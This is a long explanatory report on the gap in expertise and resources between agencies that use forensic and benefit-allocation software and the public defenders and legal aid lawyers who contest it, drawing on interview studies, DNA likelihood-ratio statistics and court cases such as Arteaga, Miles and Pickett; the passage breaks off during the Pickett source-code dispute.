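# The expertise gap between those who deploy AI and those who contest it

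## What is the expertise gap, and who stands on each side?

Government agencies and companies use software to help decide whom the police arrest, what a jury hears about a DNA sample, and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. People who lose out can dispute the decision, often through a lawyer who works for free or at public expense. The *deployer* is the body that builds, buys or uses the system. The *challenger* is the person or organisation that disputes the system or its output, usually for someone affected by it. The *expertise gap* is the difference between them in technical knowledge, access to the system, and the means to present findings credibly.

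A common contest of this kind begins when a public defender, a lawyer paid by the state to represent people who cannot afford one, receives a laboratory report on DNA from a crime scene. She has read many such reports and may not notice that software produced the result in this one. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), an interview study of 17 people in US public defence, a technology-law specialist who helps defenders described this problem. The laboratories disclosed the DNA testing and nobody was hiding the software, but prosecutors did not mention it, and defenders "didn't know what keywords to be looking out for". One defender found out only through an expert witness, who had heard a rumour that the local laboratory was bringing in the software. When the defender asked, the laboratory said it was already using it.

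Suppose the defender does notice. She needs to know how this kind of software goes wrong. For instance, an analyst enters an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a different estimate can change the result. Knowing this alone, she can't tell whether the result in her own case is wrong. To find out, she needs access to the laboratory's records and input files, and ideally to the program, which the vendor may guard as a trade secret. If someone working for her finds a fault, that person has to convince a judge, often at an admissibility hearing, where the judge decides before trial whether the jury may hear the evidence. Judges weigh the witness's credentials as well as the finding.

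A person can have knowledge, access or credibility without having the other two. A statistics professor may understand DNA mixtures better than the laboratory's analysts but never see the files. A court can order a vendor to give its source code to an office where nobody reads code. A self-taught programmer may find a real bug but not qualify as an expert witness. More money would help in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, training lawyers in statistics does not help them challenge a trade-secret claim.

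### What the systems do

The software behind the DNA report performs *probabilistic genotyping*. When a sample holds plenty of DNA from one person, an analyst can read off the profile and compare it with the defendant's. A swab from a door handle may hold small, degraded amounts from several people, and the analyst cannot tell whose is whose. So the analyst gives the program the mixture and the defendant's profile, sets the number of contributors and two rival hypotheses, and receives a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

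$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{evidence} \mid H_2)}$$

$H_1$ might be that the defendant and two unknown people left the DNA, and $H_2$ that three unknown people unrelated to him left it. A ratio of 1,000 means this mixture is a thousand times more probable if $H_1$ is true than if $H_2$ is. A ratio below 1 favours the defendant.

It does not mean that the odds are a thousand to one that he left the DNA. Those odds also depend on how likely he was to be a contributor before anyone ran the test:

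$$\text{odds after} = LR \times \text{odds before}$$

If 100,000 other people could just as easily have left the DNA, the odds that the defendant left it are 1 to 100,000 before the test. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 100, about a one per cent chance. The ratio also applies only to the two hypotheses the analyst entered. If the realistic alternative is that the defendant's brother left the DNA, the ratio falls, often steeply, because brothers share much of their DNA.

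Older DNA analysis yields a different statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen person would have the same profile. Lawyers see both statistics as a huge number inside a dense sentence, and telling them apart takes practice. Even the specialist literature contains mistakes. Jin and Salehi illustrate an incriminating likelihood ratio with a sentence that swaps the two hypotheses, so that, read literally, it favours the defendant by five billion to one.

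US laboratories have used probabilistic genotyping in casework since at least 2011. One developer says 80% of certified US laboratories use its product, are validating it, or have bought it.

Police usually use facial recognition earlier, during the investigation. An officer picks a photograph of the unknown person, perhaps a still from a security camera, sometimes edits it, and chooses a database of known faces to search. The program returns a list of candidates, and the officer compares them with the photograph by eye. By 2016 at least a quarter of the roughly 15,000 state and local police agencies in the United States had access to such a system. Many departments tell officers to treat a match as a lead and not as grounds for arrest, so a match can influence a case without reaching the jury as evidence. Researchers group facial recognition, probabilistic genotyping, gunshot detection and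 similar tools as *computational forensic software*, meaning software that processes or interprets evidence.

Benefit-allocation algorithms belong to civil law. A nurse or caseworker asks an applicant for home care a long list of questions, such as whether she can dress or eat without help. The program turns her answers into a score or category, which determines her hours of care or her budget. The arithmetic may be much simpler than anything in DNA software. But if the designers gave one answer the wrong weight or left out a medical condition, everyone affected loses care at once, and each person receives only a letter stating the reduced amount.

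### Deployers and challengers

Police departments, forensic laboratories and benefit agencies deploy these systems, and most buy the software from a vendor and rely on that vendor for much of their expertise. An officer who runs a face search may understand the program no better than the defense lawyer who later questions it. But the officer's department has a contract with the vendor, which has a commercial reason to help defend the output. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, both make and deploy their systems, so their expertise is in house.

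Public defenders bring most of the challenges in criminal cases. In civil matters such as benefits and housing, most challenges come from legal aid offices, which give free help to people with low incomes, and from nonprofit organisations that bring cases or publish their own research. The expertise gap applies less clearly to external evaluators, who test frontier labs' models, since many have strong technical staff and mainly lack the right to inspect those models.

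### Why courts depend on both sides

In the adversarial system of the United States and Britain, judges do not normally investigate. Each side presents its evidence, and the other side challenges it through cross-examination and its own experts. In France and other countries with an inquisitorial tradition, a judge can appoint an expert for the court. American judges can too, but rarely do. So if the defence cannot test a piece of software, usually nobody else in the courtroom will, and the jury hears a likelihood ratio in the billions as though the software had been tested.

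Complaints about this imbalance are much older than computers. In 1893, Clara Shortridge Foltz, California's first female lawyer, objected that court-appointed lawyers for poor defendants "have no money to spend in an investigation" (Brink, Charles and colleagues, *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing*, 2025). She proposed a public defender for every public prosecutor, and Los Angeles opened the country's first public defender's office in 1913. In Britain, police forces run their own digital forensics units, while a defendant without money depends on legal aid to hire an independent analyst. Legal aid spending per person fell by 39.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2024, according to Bar Council figures in Computer Weekly's *Unequal access*.

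*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 article by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, gives the standard account of why such imbalances last. Galanter divided litigants into *repeat players*, who fight the same kind of case many times, and *one-shotters*, who go to court once or rarely. Insurance companies and prosecutors' offices are repeat players. Someone facing a criminal charge or getting divorced is usually a one-shotter. A repeat player keeps specialists at hand and spreads their cost over many cases. It knows the court's staff and can prepare its records before any dispute begins. It can also settle cases likely to set an unfavourable precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. A one-shotter has no future case to consider and will sensibly accept a good offer, even if that leaves the legal question open.

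Forensic software fits this account closely. A laboratory validates a program once and uses it in case after case, and the analyst who testifies has usually testified before. The cost of a defence examination is charged to a single defendant's case. Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees said that prosecutors or vendors withdrew the software evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine it closely. Withdrawal may be a victory for that defendant, but the program then goes into the next case unexamined.

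A public defender's office also litigates the same issues year after year, and Galanter recognised that lawyers are repeat players. But he pointed out that professional ethics forbid a defence lawyer to sacrifice one client's case to benefit later clients, whereas a prosecutor may trade cases off against each other. An office can still save and share its briefs and transcripts, and perhaps hire a scientist, but somebody has to do that work on top of their existing cases.

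### How much time challengers have

The usual American standard, set in 1973, allowed a public defender 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. The *National Public Defense Workload Study*, published in 2023, replaced it with estimates of hours per case. A panel of 33 practitioners made the estimates using the Delphi method, revising them over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The least serious class of felony was put at 35 hours, or 59 cases a year. At that rate, 150 cases would take 5,250 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. The new standard rests largely on practitioners' judgement of what competent work requires, and a county that has to pay for it may think it generous.

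At least one state's highest court has moved close to it. From January 2026 the Washington Supreme Court requires counties to bring caseloads down to 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanour credits per lawyer per year, as Robert Boruchowitz explains in Washington State Bar News' *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (2026). A harder case can count for more credits. The state bar assumes 1,650 hours of case work a year, so the cap allows 35 hours per felony credit, compared with 11 hours per felony under the old maximum. A lawyer has to fit any inquiry into DNA software into those hours, along with client visits, motions and the trial. The court gave counties ten years to comply, and it is not clear who will pay. Counties spent about $240 million on public defence in 2025, and the state gave them $6 million.

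In California, Brink and colleagues found that public defender offices typically have 20–45% fewer lawyers than the district attorney's office in the same county. Of the 33 offices that supplied verified staffing data, none met the national standard for support staff (investigators, social workers, paralegals and administrative assistants). An office without enough of these staff is unlikely to hire statisticians. Lawyers also told the researchers that they often cannot finish reading the evidence prosecutors hand over. For software evidence, this may matter more than any shortage of experts, because a lawyer who has not read the laboratory report closely will not know there is a reason to consult one.

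Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, says in Marketplace's *The nationwide public defense system is at a "breaking point"* (2026) that California counties spend 56 cents on defence for every dollar on prosecution. The comparison is rough. Equal budgets would not be the obvious target, because prosecutors carry the burden of proof and also handle cases in which the defendant hires a private lawyer. But police investigations and much laboratory work generally come out of other budgets, so the prosecution's real advantage is larger than the ratio suggests.

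Some public defenders have begun to refuse new cases. San Francisco's public defender, Manohar Raju, told his staff in May 2025 to turn down some new clients. A court later held him in contempt and fined him $26,000, and at the start of December 2026 he was still waiting for a ruling on his appeal. That same week, the Los Angeles County office, the largest public defence agency in the country, said it would turn away potentially hundreds of people charged with minor crimes in Long Beach over three months (Chien, 2026, *L.A. Public Defender, Overburdened, Will Refuse Some New Cases*). The trend differs in Oregon, where more than 4,000 defendants had no lawyer in April 2025 but the governor says the number waiting fell by two-thirds in a year (Merison, 2026, *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*). Even defendants who have a lawyer may not have one with time to question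 software.

People who dispute a benefit decision generally have no right to a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), the nonprofit through which Congress funds civil legal aid, uses "justice gap" to mean the difference between the help low-income Americans need with civil legal problems and the help available to them. Its most recent survey found that they got no help, or not enough, with 92% of those problems. The corporation cites that figure when it asks Congress for money, and what counts as "enough" is a matter of judgement, but even a much lower figure would mean that most problems went without adequate help.

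The corporation's funding is uncertain too. Congress gave it $540 million for 2026. For 2027, the corporation asked for $2.14 billion, while the White House proposed $21 million to close it down, as the corporation reported in *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee then voted for $268 million, according to *House advances funding bill that would leave 2.8 million Americans without legal help* (2026).

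Local offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, or about 1.8 million a year, according to a 2022 estimate. The share may now be higher, because the offices have lost more than 30% of their funding from other sources since 2023. Of the people they help, 29% get full representation, according to the *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*, and the rest get advice or a brief service. Together, the two percentages imply that about one eligible applicant in seven gets a lawyer for the whole case, which a challenge to a benefit algorithm normally requires. However, a ruling against the algorithm in one client's case may apply to everyone the agency scored with it.

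## How do public defenders examine software evidence, and where are they stopped?

Jin and Salehi interviewed 13 public defenders and four people who help them: two technologists, a scientist and a technology-law specialist. Most of the interviews, held between December 2022 and August 2023, lasted about an hour. The researchers recruited through a defence lawyers' mailing list and their own contacts, then asked for introductions to people in other regions. Lawyers who volunteer for such a study have probably thought more about forensic software than most of their colleagues, so the study may understate how often defenders miss it. The researchers interviewed no judges, prosecutors, police officers, laboratory staff or vendors, so everything about those people's conduct comes from the lawyers who oppose them. The 17 interviews also don't establish how often challenges fail in the ways they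 describe.

### Finding out about the software

The defence normally receives a laboratory's DNA report, even if the report doesn't name the program that produced the result. Facial recognition may leave no trace in the file. The defender then learns that an eyewitness picked her client out of a set of photographs, but has no reason to ask how his photograph got there. Five participants believed that police were hiding their use of facial recognition, and one said that officers wrote up cases so that "you wouldn't understand how they got from no suspect to suspect".

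Defenders are inclined to suspect the police, but journalists found something similar. In October 2024 the Washington Post published *Police Seldom Disclose Use of Facial Recognition Despite False Arrests*, an investigation that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) has since cited in court. According to Biometric Update's summary, police had been obscuring their use of the technology, which denied defendants the chance to contest it.

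Judges may also not know that an identification came from software. In Ohio, a detective sought a warrant to search the home of Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, and presented him as positively identified. The identification came from Clearview AI, a face-search company that describes its results as investigative leads only. The detective left Clearview out of the affidavit, according to NACDL's *State v. Tolbert*, which gives the defence's side. The trial judge threw out the evidence in January 2025 and likened the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The case then went to an appeals court.

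Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, makes a more serious allegation. Facial recognition software flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says the match was wrong. In a proposed new version, filed on 30 November 2026, he alleges that police had also run other searches, that some facial recognition results contradicted the match, and that licence-plate readers had no hits for his vehicles. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports his claim that nobody showed these results to the judge who signed the arrest warrant. If he is right, the judge needed to know about the results that pointed away from him as well as about the software.

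### Asking for the records

Once a defender knows about the software, she asks for its records through *discovery*, the exchange of evidence before trial. The US Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* also requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the defendant, even if nobody asks for it. *Litigating AI in the U.S. Criminal Legal System*, a set of training slides for defence lawyers, lists what to ask about: the program itself, the agency's usual practice, what happened in this case, who ran the search, and how the software was validated. The lawyer also has to justify the request by saying what she hopes to prove, for instance that the program is unreliable or that the analyst misread its output, which is hard to do for a system she has never seen.

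Some of the records do not exist. One of Jin and Salehi's participants asked a software company for its bug reports and learned there were none. Another said that police only had to keep a screenshot of the first eight faces from a search that might return 200, so the defence would not find out if the real culprit was further down the list.

Where records exist, vendors and agencies may withhold them as trade secrets or require a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Participants also described harmful delays. Clients sat in jail while the government dealt with a request, sometimes because the prosecutor had misunderstood it, and some records arrived just before trial.

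### Testing the result

Vendors and laboratories run validation studies, which test a program on samples with known answers. Participants complained that the tests were easier than real casework. One had seen no study of a widely used gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic noise might distort its estimate of where a shot came from. Another thought that developers were not testing DNA software on mixtures as complex as the ones laboratories use it on. Several objected that the people running the studies had a financial or professional interest in a good result. These complaints don't show that the programs are wrong, but they do mean that a defender can learn little from a published accuracy figure about the result in her own case.

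Facial recognition scores measure how similar two images are, according to Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Each system has its own scale, and the score is not a statistical confidence level in the usual sense. A 93% match, like the one in Dillon's case, therefore does not mean a 93% chance that the police have the right man. Police may also set a low threshold so that the list of candidates is always full, so a search can return ten plausible faces when the right person is not in the database.

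A defender may want the laboratory to run its DNA software again, because laboratories typically test only the prosecution's pair of hypotheses. If the defence case is that the defendant's brother touched the door handle, she needs a likelihood ratio for that account. She rarely has the software or training to calculate it, so she has to ask the laboratory. Some laboratories tell the prosecutor about such requests or seek the prosecutor's permission first, which reveals her strategy. One defender expected any prosecutor who heard early about a problem with the DNA to try to fix it. Two other participants had never had trouble consulting their local laboratory.

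Laboratory staff would probably explain this differently. A defendant has no duty to disclose his account of events, so an analyst often has only the prosecution's account to test. The analyst may also see the prosecutor or the police as the customer, and consider it normal to tell them about extra work on a sample. One defender suggested that laboratories should routinely test several alternative hypotheses, so that the defence would not have to reveal its thinking by asking.

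### Getting a hearing

Police and prosecutors often call a facial recognition match an *investigative lead*, a modest-sounding label that can stop the defence from challenging the software.

After the search, the detective on the case puts the chosen face in a photo array, typically with five photographs of other people, and shows it to a witness. The witness picks the suspect, and police arrest him. At trial the prosecution calls the witness and doesn't mention the search. Admissibility hearings cover only evidence that a party wants to put before the jury, so the judge has no software evidence to examine. The defence can ask for a separate hearing on the identification, but there the judge considers whether the police steered the witness or made the suspect stand out, not why his photograph was in the array. One defender asked judges to extend admissibility hearings to investigative uses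 of software, and most refused.

The rule has some logic, since police follow up rumours and anonymous tips all the time, and judges do not test a tip's reliability before they let a witness testify. But facial recognition software selects suspects by their looks, which a tipster does not usually do. If the culprit is missing from the database, the program returns the people who most resemble him. A witness who then picks out the lookalike seems to confirm the match, but may have been misled by the same resemblance.

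### Persuading the judge and jury

Prosecutors present DNA results to juries, so defenders can get hearings on the software that produced them. Several participants said that judges admitted the results because they saw the software as ordinary DNA testing, which few experts dispute when the sample is large and comes from one person. Participants also thought that judges deferred to police and prosecutors. One said that local judges depended on reappointment and would not risk it by ruling against a tool the police considered necessary. Judges might reply that the defence's arguments were weak, and the study provides no way to check this.

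Jurors, participants said, hear "DNA" and stop doubting, a habit that lawyers blame on television and call the CSI effect. The technology-law specialist gave the example of a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion, which a juror can't picture and so takes for certainty. Defenders had the opposite worry about error rates. A rate of 0.001% sounds like nothing, yet it can matter more than the ratio. Suppose mistakes of any kind, including swapped samples, wrongly implicate one innocent person in every 100,000 tested. A report that implicates the defendant is then at most about 100,000 times more probable if he left the DNA than if he did not:

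$$LR_{\text{report}} \leq \frac{1}{0.00001} = 100{,}000$$

The program can print a ratio in the octillions, but that number holds only if nothing went wrong. Explaining this to a jury takes a good witness, and all the defenders in the study considered expert witnesses crucial. Some cases never reach a jury because the defence lawyer also sees "DNA", assumes the case is lost, and advises a plea.

### Withdrawn evidence and plea offers

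Other challenges end just as they start to work, because the prosecution or the vendor withdraws the software evidence. Sometimes the prosecutor instead offers a plea deal so good that the defender can't responsibly advise her client to refuse it. Some participants said they aimed for these outcomes, and six had mixed feelings about them.

The client faces a weaker case or gets a shorter sentence, but the next defender has no ruling on the software to cite, and perhaps none of the records that would have shown whether it was reliable. These outcomes may also distort case law. If prosecutors withdraw software evidence when it looks weak and defend it when it looks strong, published rulings will disproportionately involve strong evidence, and judges who rely on those rulings will think the software more reliable than it is.

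Prosecutors may have ordinary reasons for doing this. When they have plenty of other evidence, a long fight over one program isn't worth the time, and a plea spares witnesses a trial. The interviews can't show whether prosecutors are acting for these reasons, to protect the software, or both.

### *State v. Arteaga*

Francisco Arteaga met most of these obstacles in one case. In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and took $8,950. A state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still from it, ran a search and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of photo arrays, though one had not been there during the robbery and recognised the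 man from earlier visits. Arteaga said he had been with relatives elsewhere, but the person who could have confirmed this died of COVID-19, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

The defendant's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph and the list of candidates. The trial judge refused the rest. She reasoned that the material was outside the prosecutors' control, that the software had only supplied a photograph, and that the arrest rested on what the witnesses said. There would be no reliability hearing because the prosecution was not offering the software as evidence at trial.

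In June 2023, three judges of the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed her ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* and ordered prosecutors to produce the other eleven items. These included the program's source code and error rates, every edited version of the photograph searched, and the analyst's qualifications. The judges let the eyewitness identifications stand but treated disclosure as a separate matter. They pointed out that if the software had picked the wrong man, the array would have contained no robber for the witness to choose. The records might also point to another suspect. No one, including the judges, could know whether the material would help Arteaga without seeing it.

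Prosecutors had argued that Arteaga should subpoena New York himself. They had some support because the same court had told a defendant in an earlier breath-testing case to subpoena a private contractor's repair records. The judges replied that the New York police had run the search at the prosecution's request, and that the State bore the burden while the technology was new and untested.

Arteaga never received the records. Prosecutors now said they couldn't obtain them, which they hadn't told the appeal judges. The main reason they gave was that the search had taken place in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty and went home to his children. The plea legally settles his guilt, though the defence never got to test the match. The ruling may have done more for others. Arteaga recalls a stranger in a courthouse cell who hugged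 him and said he was going home because of Arteaga's case.

Prosecutors did not appeal, so the ruling became law in New Jersey, but they did not comply with it. In 2024 Tamar Lerer, who runs the forensic science unit at the state public defender's office, told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors still claimed to have no information about the software and told defenders to issue their own subpoenas. "The defense is not supposed to be a regulatory agency," she said. The state attorney general's office had invited public comment on a facial recognition policy in February 2022 but had taken no action since.

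### What courts have done since

Before Arteaga's case, the defence in *Lynch v. State* (2019), in Florida, asked for disclosure and lost, as Garrett (2025) notes in *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*. But in some child pornography cases, federal judges had ordered access to the programs that investigators used to find suspects.

New Jersey's highest court took up the issue in the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors charged with a 2021 murder in Jersey City. An informant watched footage from shortly before the shooting, recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy", and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the man's profile photograph through facial recognition and got Miles's police photograph, among others. The informant confirmed that Miles's photograph showed Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in other footage, but no witness identified him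 as the shooter.

Prosecutors told the court that the search was irrelevant because the informant's tip would have led officers to the same people anyway. New Jersey's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), added that the software had played a minimal role and would not feature at trial. The attorney general conceded that prosecutors should disclose basic facts about how police used the software, which are easy to produce and more likely to matter, but argued that they should reveal its inner workings only if the defence shows a strong need. The State of New Jersey (2026) pointed out that prosecutors had already handed over the photograph searched, the candidate lists and the police report that mentioned the search.

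Miles was eighth out of ten on one of those lists, and five different pictures of him filled the first five places on the other. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear where the search results had come from.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered prosecutors to identify the software and disclose how police had used it, and said that most defendants would need at least this much for a fair trial. The court held that prosecutors could not avoid disclosure by calling the search investigative. But it declined to make Arteaga's 13 items a checklist for every case, and it reversed the order to produce source code.

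| What the defence wanted | *Arteaga* (2023) | *Miles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Ordered | Ordered |
| Error rates | Ordered, with the method of calculation | Ordered, including public documentation |
| Photograph searched, with any edits | Ordered | Ordered |
| Matched photograph and candidate list | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Analyst's report and qualifications | Ordered | Ordered |
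| Source code | Ordered | Refused for now |

If prosecutors show good reason to protect proprietary material, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for it. Arteaga had an expert who explained why the details of the model and its training data mattered. Miles's lawyer had copied Arteaga's list word for word, and told the justices that he did not know how helpful the code would be. It's hard to fault the justices for refusing on that record, and the defense may ask again once it has the basic facts. Still, the ruling means that a defendant needs an expert to obtain the material as well as to examine it.

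People police arrest by mistake can also sue. By June 2026, over a dozen wrongful arrests had been linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That count cannot include cases where nobody discovered the facial recognition search. Wrongful-arrest suits often depend on whether the officer had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for the arrest. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed against a detective accused of relying on a match alone. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

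Porcha Woodruff had lost a similar suit in Detroit in August 2025. Police arrested her over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. They had first put her photograph in a line-up, and the judge found that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Two rulings from different courts are weak evidence of a pattern, but they suggest that an officer is safer from a lawsuit once a witness has picked the software's candidate, even though the witness may only have confirmed a resemblance. Detroit had agreed in 2024 to tighten its line-up rules and document each facial recognition search on new forms, under a *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* that ended another suit.

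Christopher Gatlin is trying to hold the software's maker responsible as well. Police in St Louis had spent months looking for an attacker whose face was half hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. A detective ran a blurry still through facial recognition, which returned several people, and built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the scene. Under the city's policy, such results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to rely on them alone, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail according to the Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*, and about two years according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026).

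Gatlin's lawsuit, *Gatlin v. Welle*, now includes a product liability claim against Amazon Web Services, which makes the Rekognition software the police used. Amazon says its terms of service prohibit police from using Rekognition in criminal investigations. If the claim survives, Gatlin's lawyers could seek records about the software directly from Amazon instead of depending on what the police or a prosecutor had kept.

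## What does it take to find an error in forensic software?

A defence lawyer who obtains every record she asked for still has to work out whether the program made an error in her client's case. The best-documented attempts to find such errors concern probabilistic genotyping software. Prosecutors present its results to juries, so defence experts have had a reason to examine it, and court orders have occasionally allowed them to.

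### Ways to test a program

Reading the validation studies is the easiest check. They show who tested the program, which kinds of DNA mixture they tried, and how often the program wrongly linked someone to a mixture. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) discusses eight studies of TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Mark Perlin, the company's founder, co-wrote seven of them and was thanked for his guidance in the eighth. His involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but whoever designs a study picks the samples, and a program that handles two-person mixtures well may fail on five-person ones.

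An expert who can run the program can test it on samples she chooses. She takes DNA mixtures whose contributors she knows, compares them with the profiles of people who left no DNA, and counts the false inclusions, which are likelihood ratios above 1 for those people. This gives her an error rate, which she could not get by reading the code. The test doesn't explain the errors, and it misses any fault that her samples don't trigger.

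Nor can she check a single likelihood ratio against the right answer, because there isn't one. A blood test can show that a breathalyser reading is wrong, but a likelihood ratio depends on modelling assumptions that nobody can verify exactly. She can still look for systematic exaggeration. Evidence with a ratio of $x$ is by definition $x$ times less probable if $H_2$ is true than if $H_1$ is, so high ratios should be rare among people who contributed nothing:

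$$P(LR \geq x \mid H_2) \leq \frac{1}{x}$$

Of 10,000 such people, about ten at most should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If 50 do, the program overstates the evidence. This check works only for ratios small enough to turn up in testing. Nobody can run trillions of comparisons, so the accuracy of a ratio in the trillions depends on the model holding far beyond the range anyone can test directly.

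The expert can also keep the defendant's sample and change the values the analyst entered, such as the number of contributors or the figure for genetic diversity in the population. Abebe and colleagues cite research in which changing the diversity figure altered the ratios substantially. They also mention a 2016 case in which two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same DNA. A large difference shows how much the reported number depends on someone's choices, though it doesn't show which result is better.

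The choice of hypotheses can matter most. In an invented case, the evidence has a probability of 0.02 if the defendant contributed to the sample and 0.00002 if an unrelated stranger did. If the alternative is the defendant's brother, the probability is 0.005. The two ratios are:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.00002} = 1{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4$$

Both are correct answers to different questions. Suppose the other evidence shows that one of the two brothers touched the door handle but doesn't show which one. The odds are then 4 to 1 that it was the defendant, so there is a one in five chance that it was his brother. A program with flawless code and a perfect validation record would still print 1,000 if the analyst asked only about strangers.

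Reading the source code, the instructions that programmers write, takes longest. A reader may find a plain mistake, a departure from the published method, or a step that no manual mentions. To learn how often it changes a result, she has to run the program, ideally with and without the suspect lines.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote a probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases starting in 2011. For years, the office successfully opposed defence requests for the source code. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni became the first to make the office give the code to a defence team, though she barred the parties from discussing it, ProPublica reported. The defence experts, including the engineer Nathaniel Adams, found a function the office had never disclosed.

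FST compares DNA at 15 places on the genome (loci) where people carry different variants. It calculates a likelihood ratio for each locus and multiplies the 15 together. The undisclosed function added up the frequencies of the sample's variants in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97% in any of them, FST dropped the locus, which has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Dropping a locus that has a ratio of 0.01 because the defendant's variants are missing from the sample makes the final ratio 100 times larger. Dropping a locus with a ratio of 5 makes the final ratio five times smaller, which helps the defendant.

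The office apparently added the function in 2011, when it took FST offline for repairs soon after launching it. It did not report the change to the state commission that had approved the program. An official later said there was no need, because the change did not affect FST's methodology.

Caproni unsealed the code at ProPublica's request, which let outsiders test that claim. For *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The team included Adams and two lawyers from public defence offices, so it had a stake in the result. The function removed data from 104 of the mixtures, almost a quarter. The researchers then compared 40 of those 104 with 700 people who had contributed to none of them, making 28,000 comparisons. Turning the function on changed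 five correct exclusions, involving four people, into false inclusions, and four false inclusions into correct exclusions.

Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. They called the number of affected results modest and found no sign that the office had meant to harm defendants. Their detailed results are milder still, with five changes in each direction and 23 false inclusions in total whether the function was on or off. These results are weaker than the usual account, repeated in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), that the flaw tended to overestimate guilt.

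The review's firmer finding is that the office used a program in court that differed from the one it had described in sworn testimony and publications. An unchanged average also doesn't help someone whose favourable evidence the program discarded. A lawyer could not have learned of this from the published validation study. The laboratory could have found the effect by rerunning its 439 mixtures after the repair, but for years nobody outside the laboratory could do the same because they had no copy of the program. The office has since replaced FST with STRmix, a widely used commercial program. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the office told Caproni it "continues to stand behind the science".

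### *State v. Pickett*

The New Jersey Appellate Division gave great weight to the New York findings in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett within a few blocks, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Analysts using ordinary DNA methods linked him to the mask but could not interpret the swabs from the gun. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

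No New Jersey court had ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held an admissibility hearing, where Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code. Perlin replied that it was a trade secret. The company had patented the program but kept the code out of the patent documents, and he said at least ten other groups had developed similar software.

He also argued that the code would be of little use. It had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, and someone who read ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. That is 17,000 hours, at whatever hourly rate the expert charges. (He was describing a human reader, before AI tools could review code.)

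Cybergenetics offered an inspection instead. The defence expert would read the code on an isolated computer, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on camera. He could take notes only by hand and would have to surrender them afterwards. Any breach would automatically cost him $1,000,000. After long negotiations, prosecutors agreed that he could keep his notes and work at their office. They still insisted on handwritten notes and the million-dollar penalty, even for negligence, and they wanted the defence to carry $3 million in liability insurance.

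Adams, now working for Pickett's lawyers, said he needed to run the code as well as look at it. He also objected to a ban on email, because he would have to consult biologists and statisticians. The trial judge said the defence could come and take notes, and refused to order anything more.

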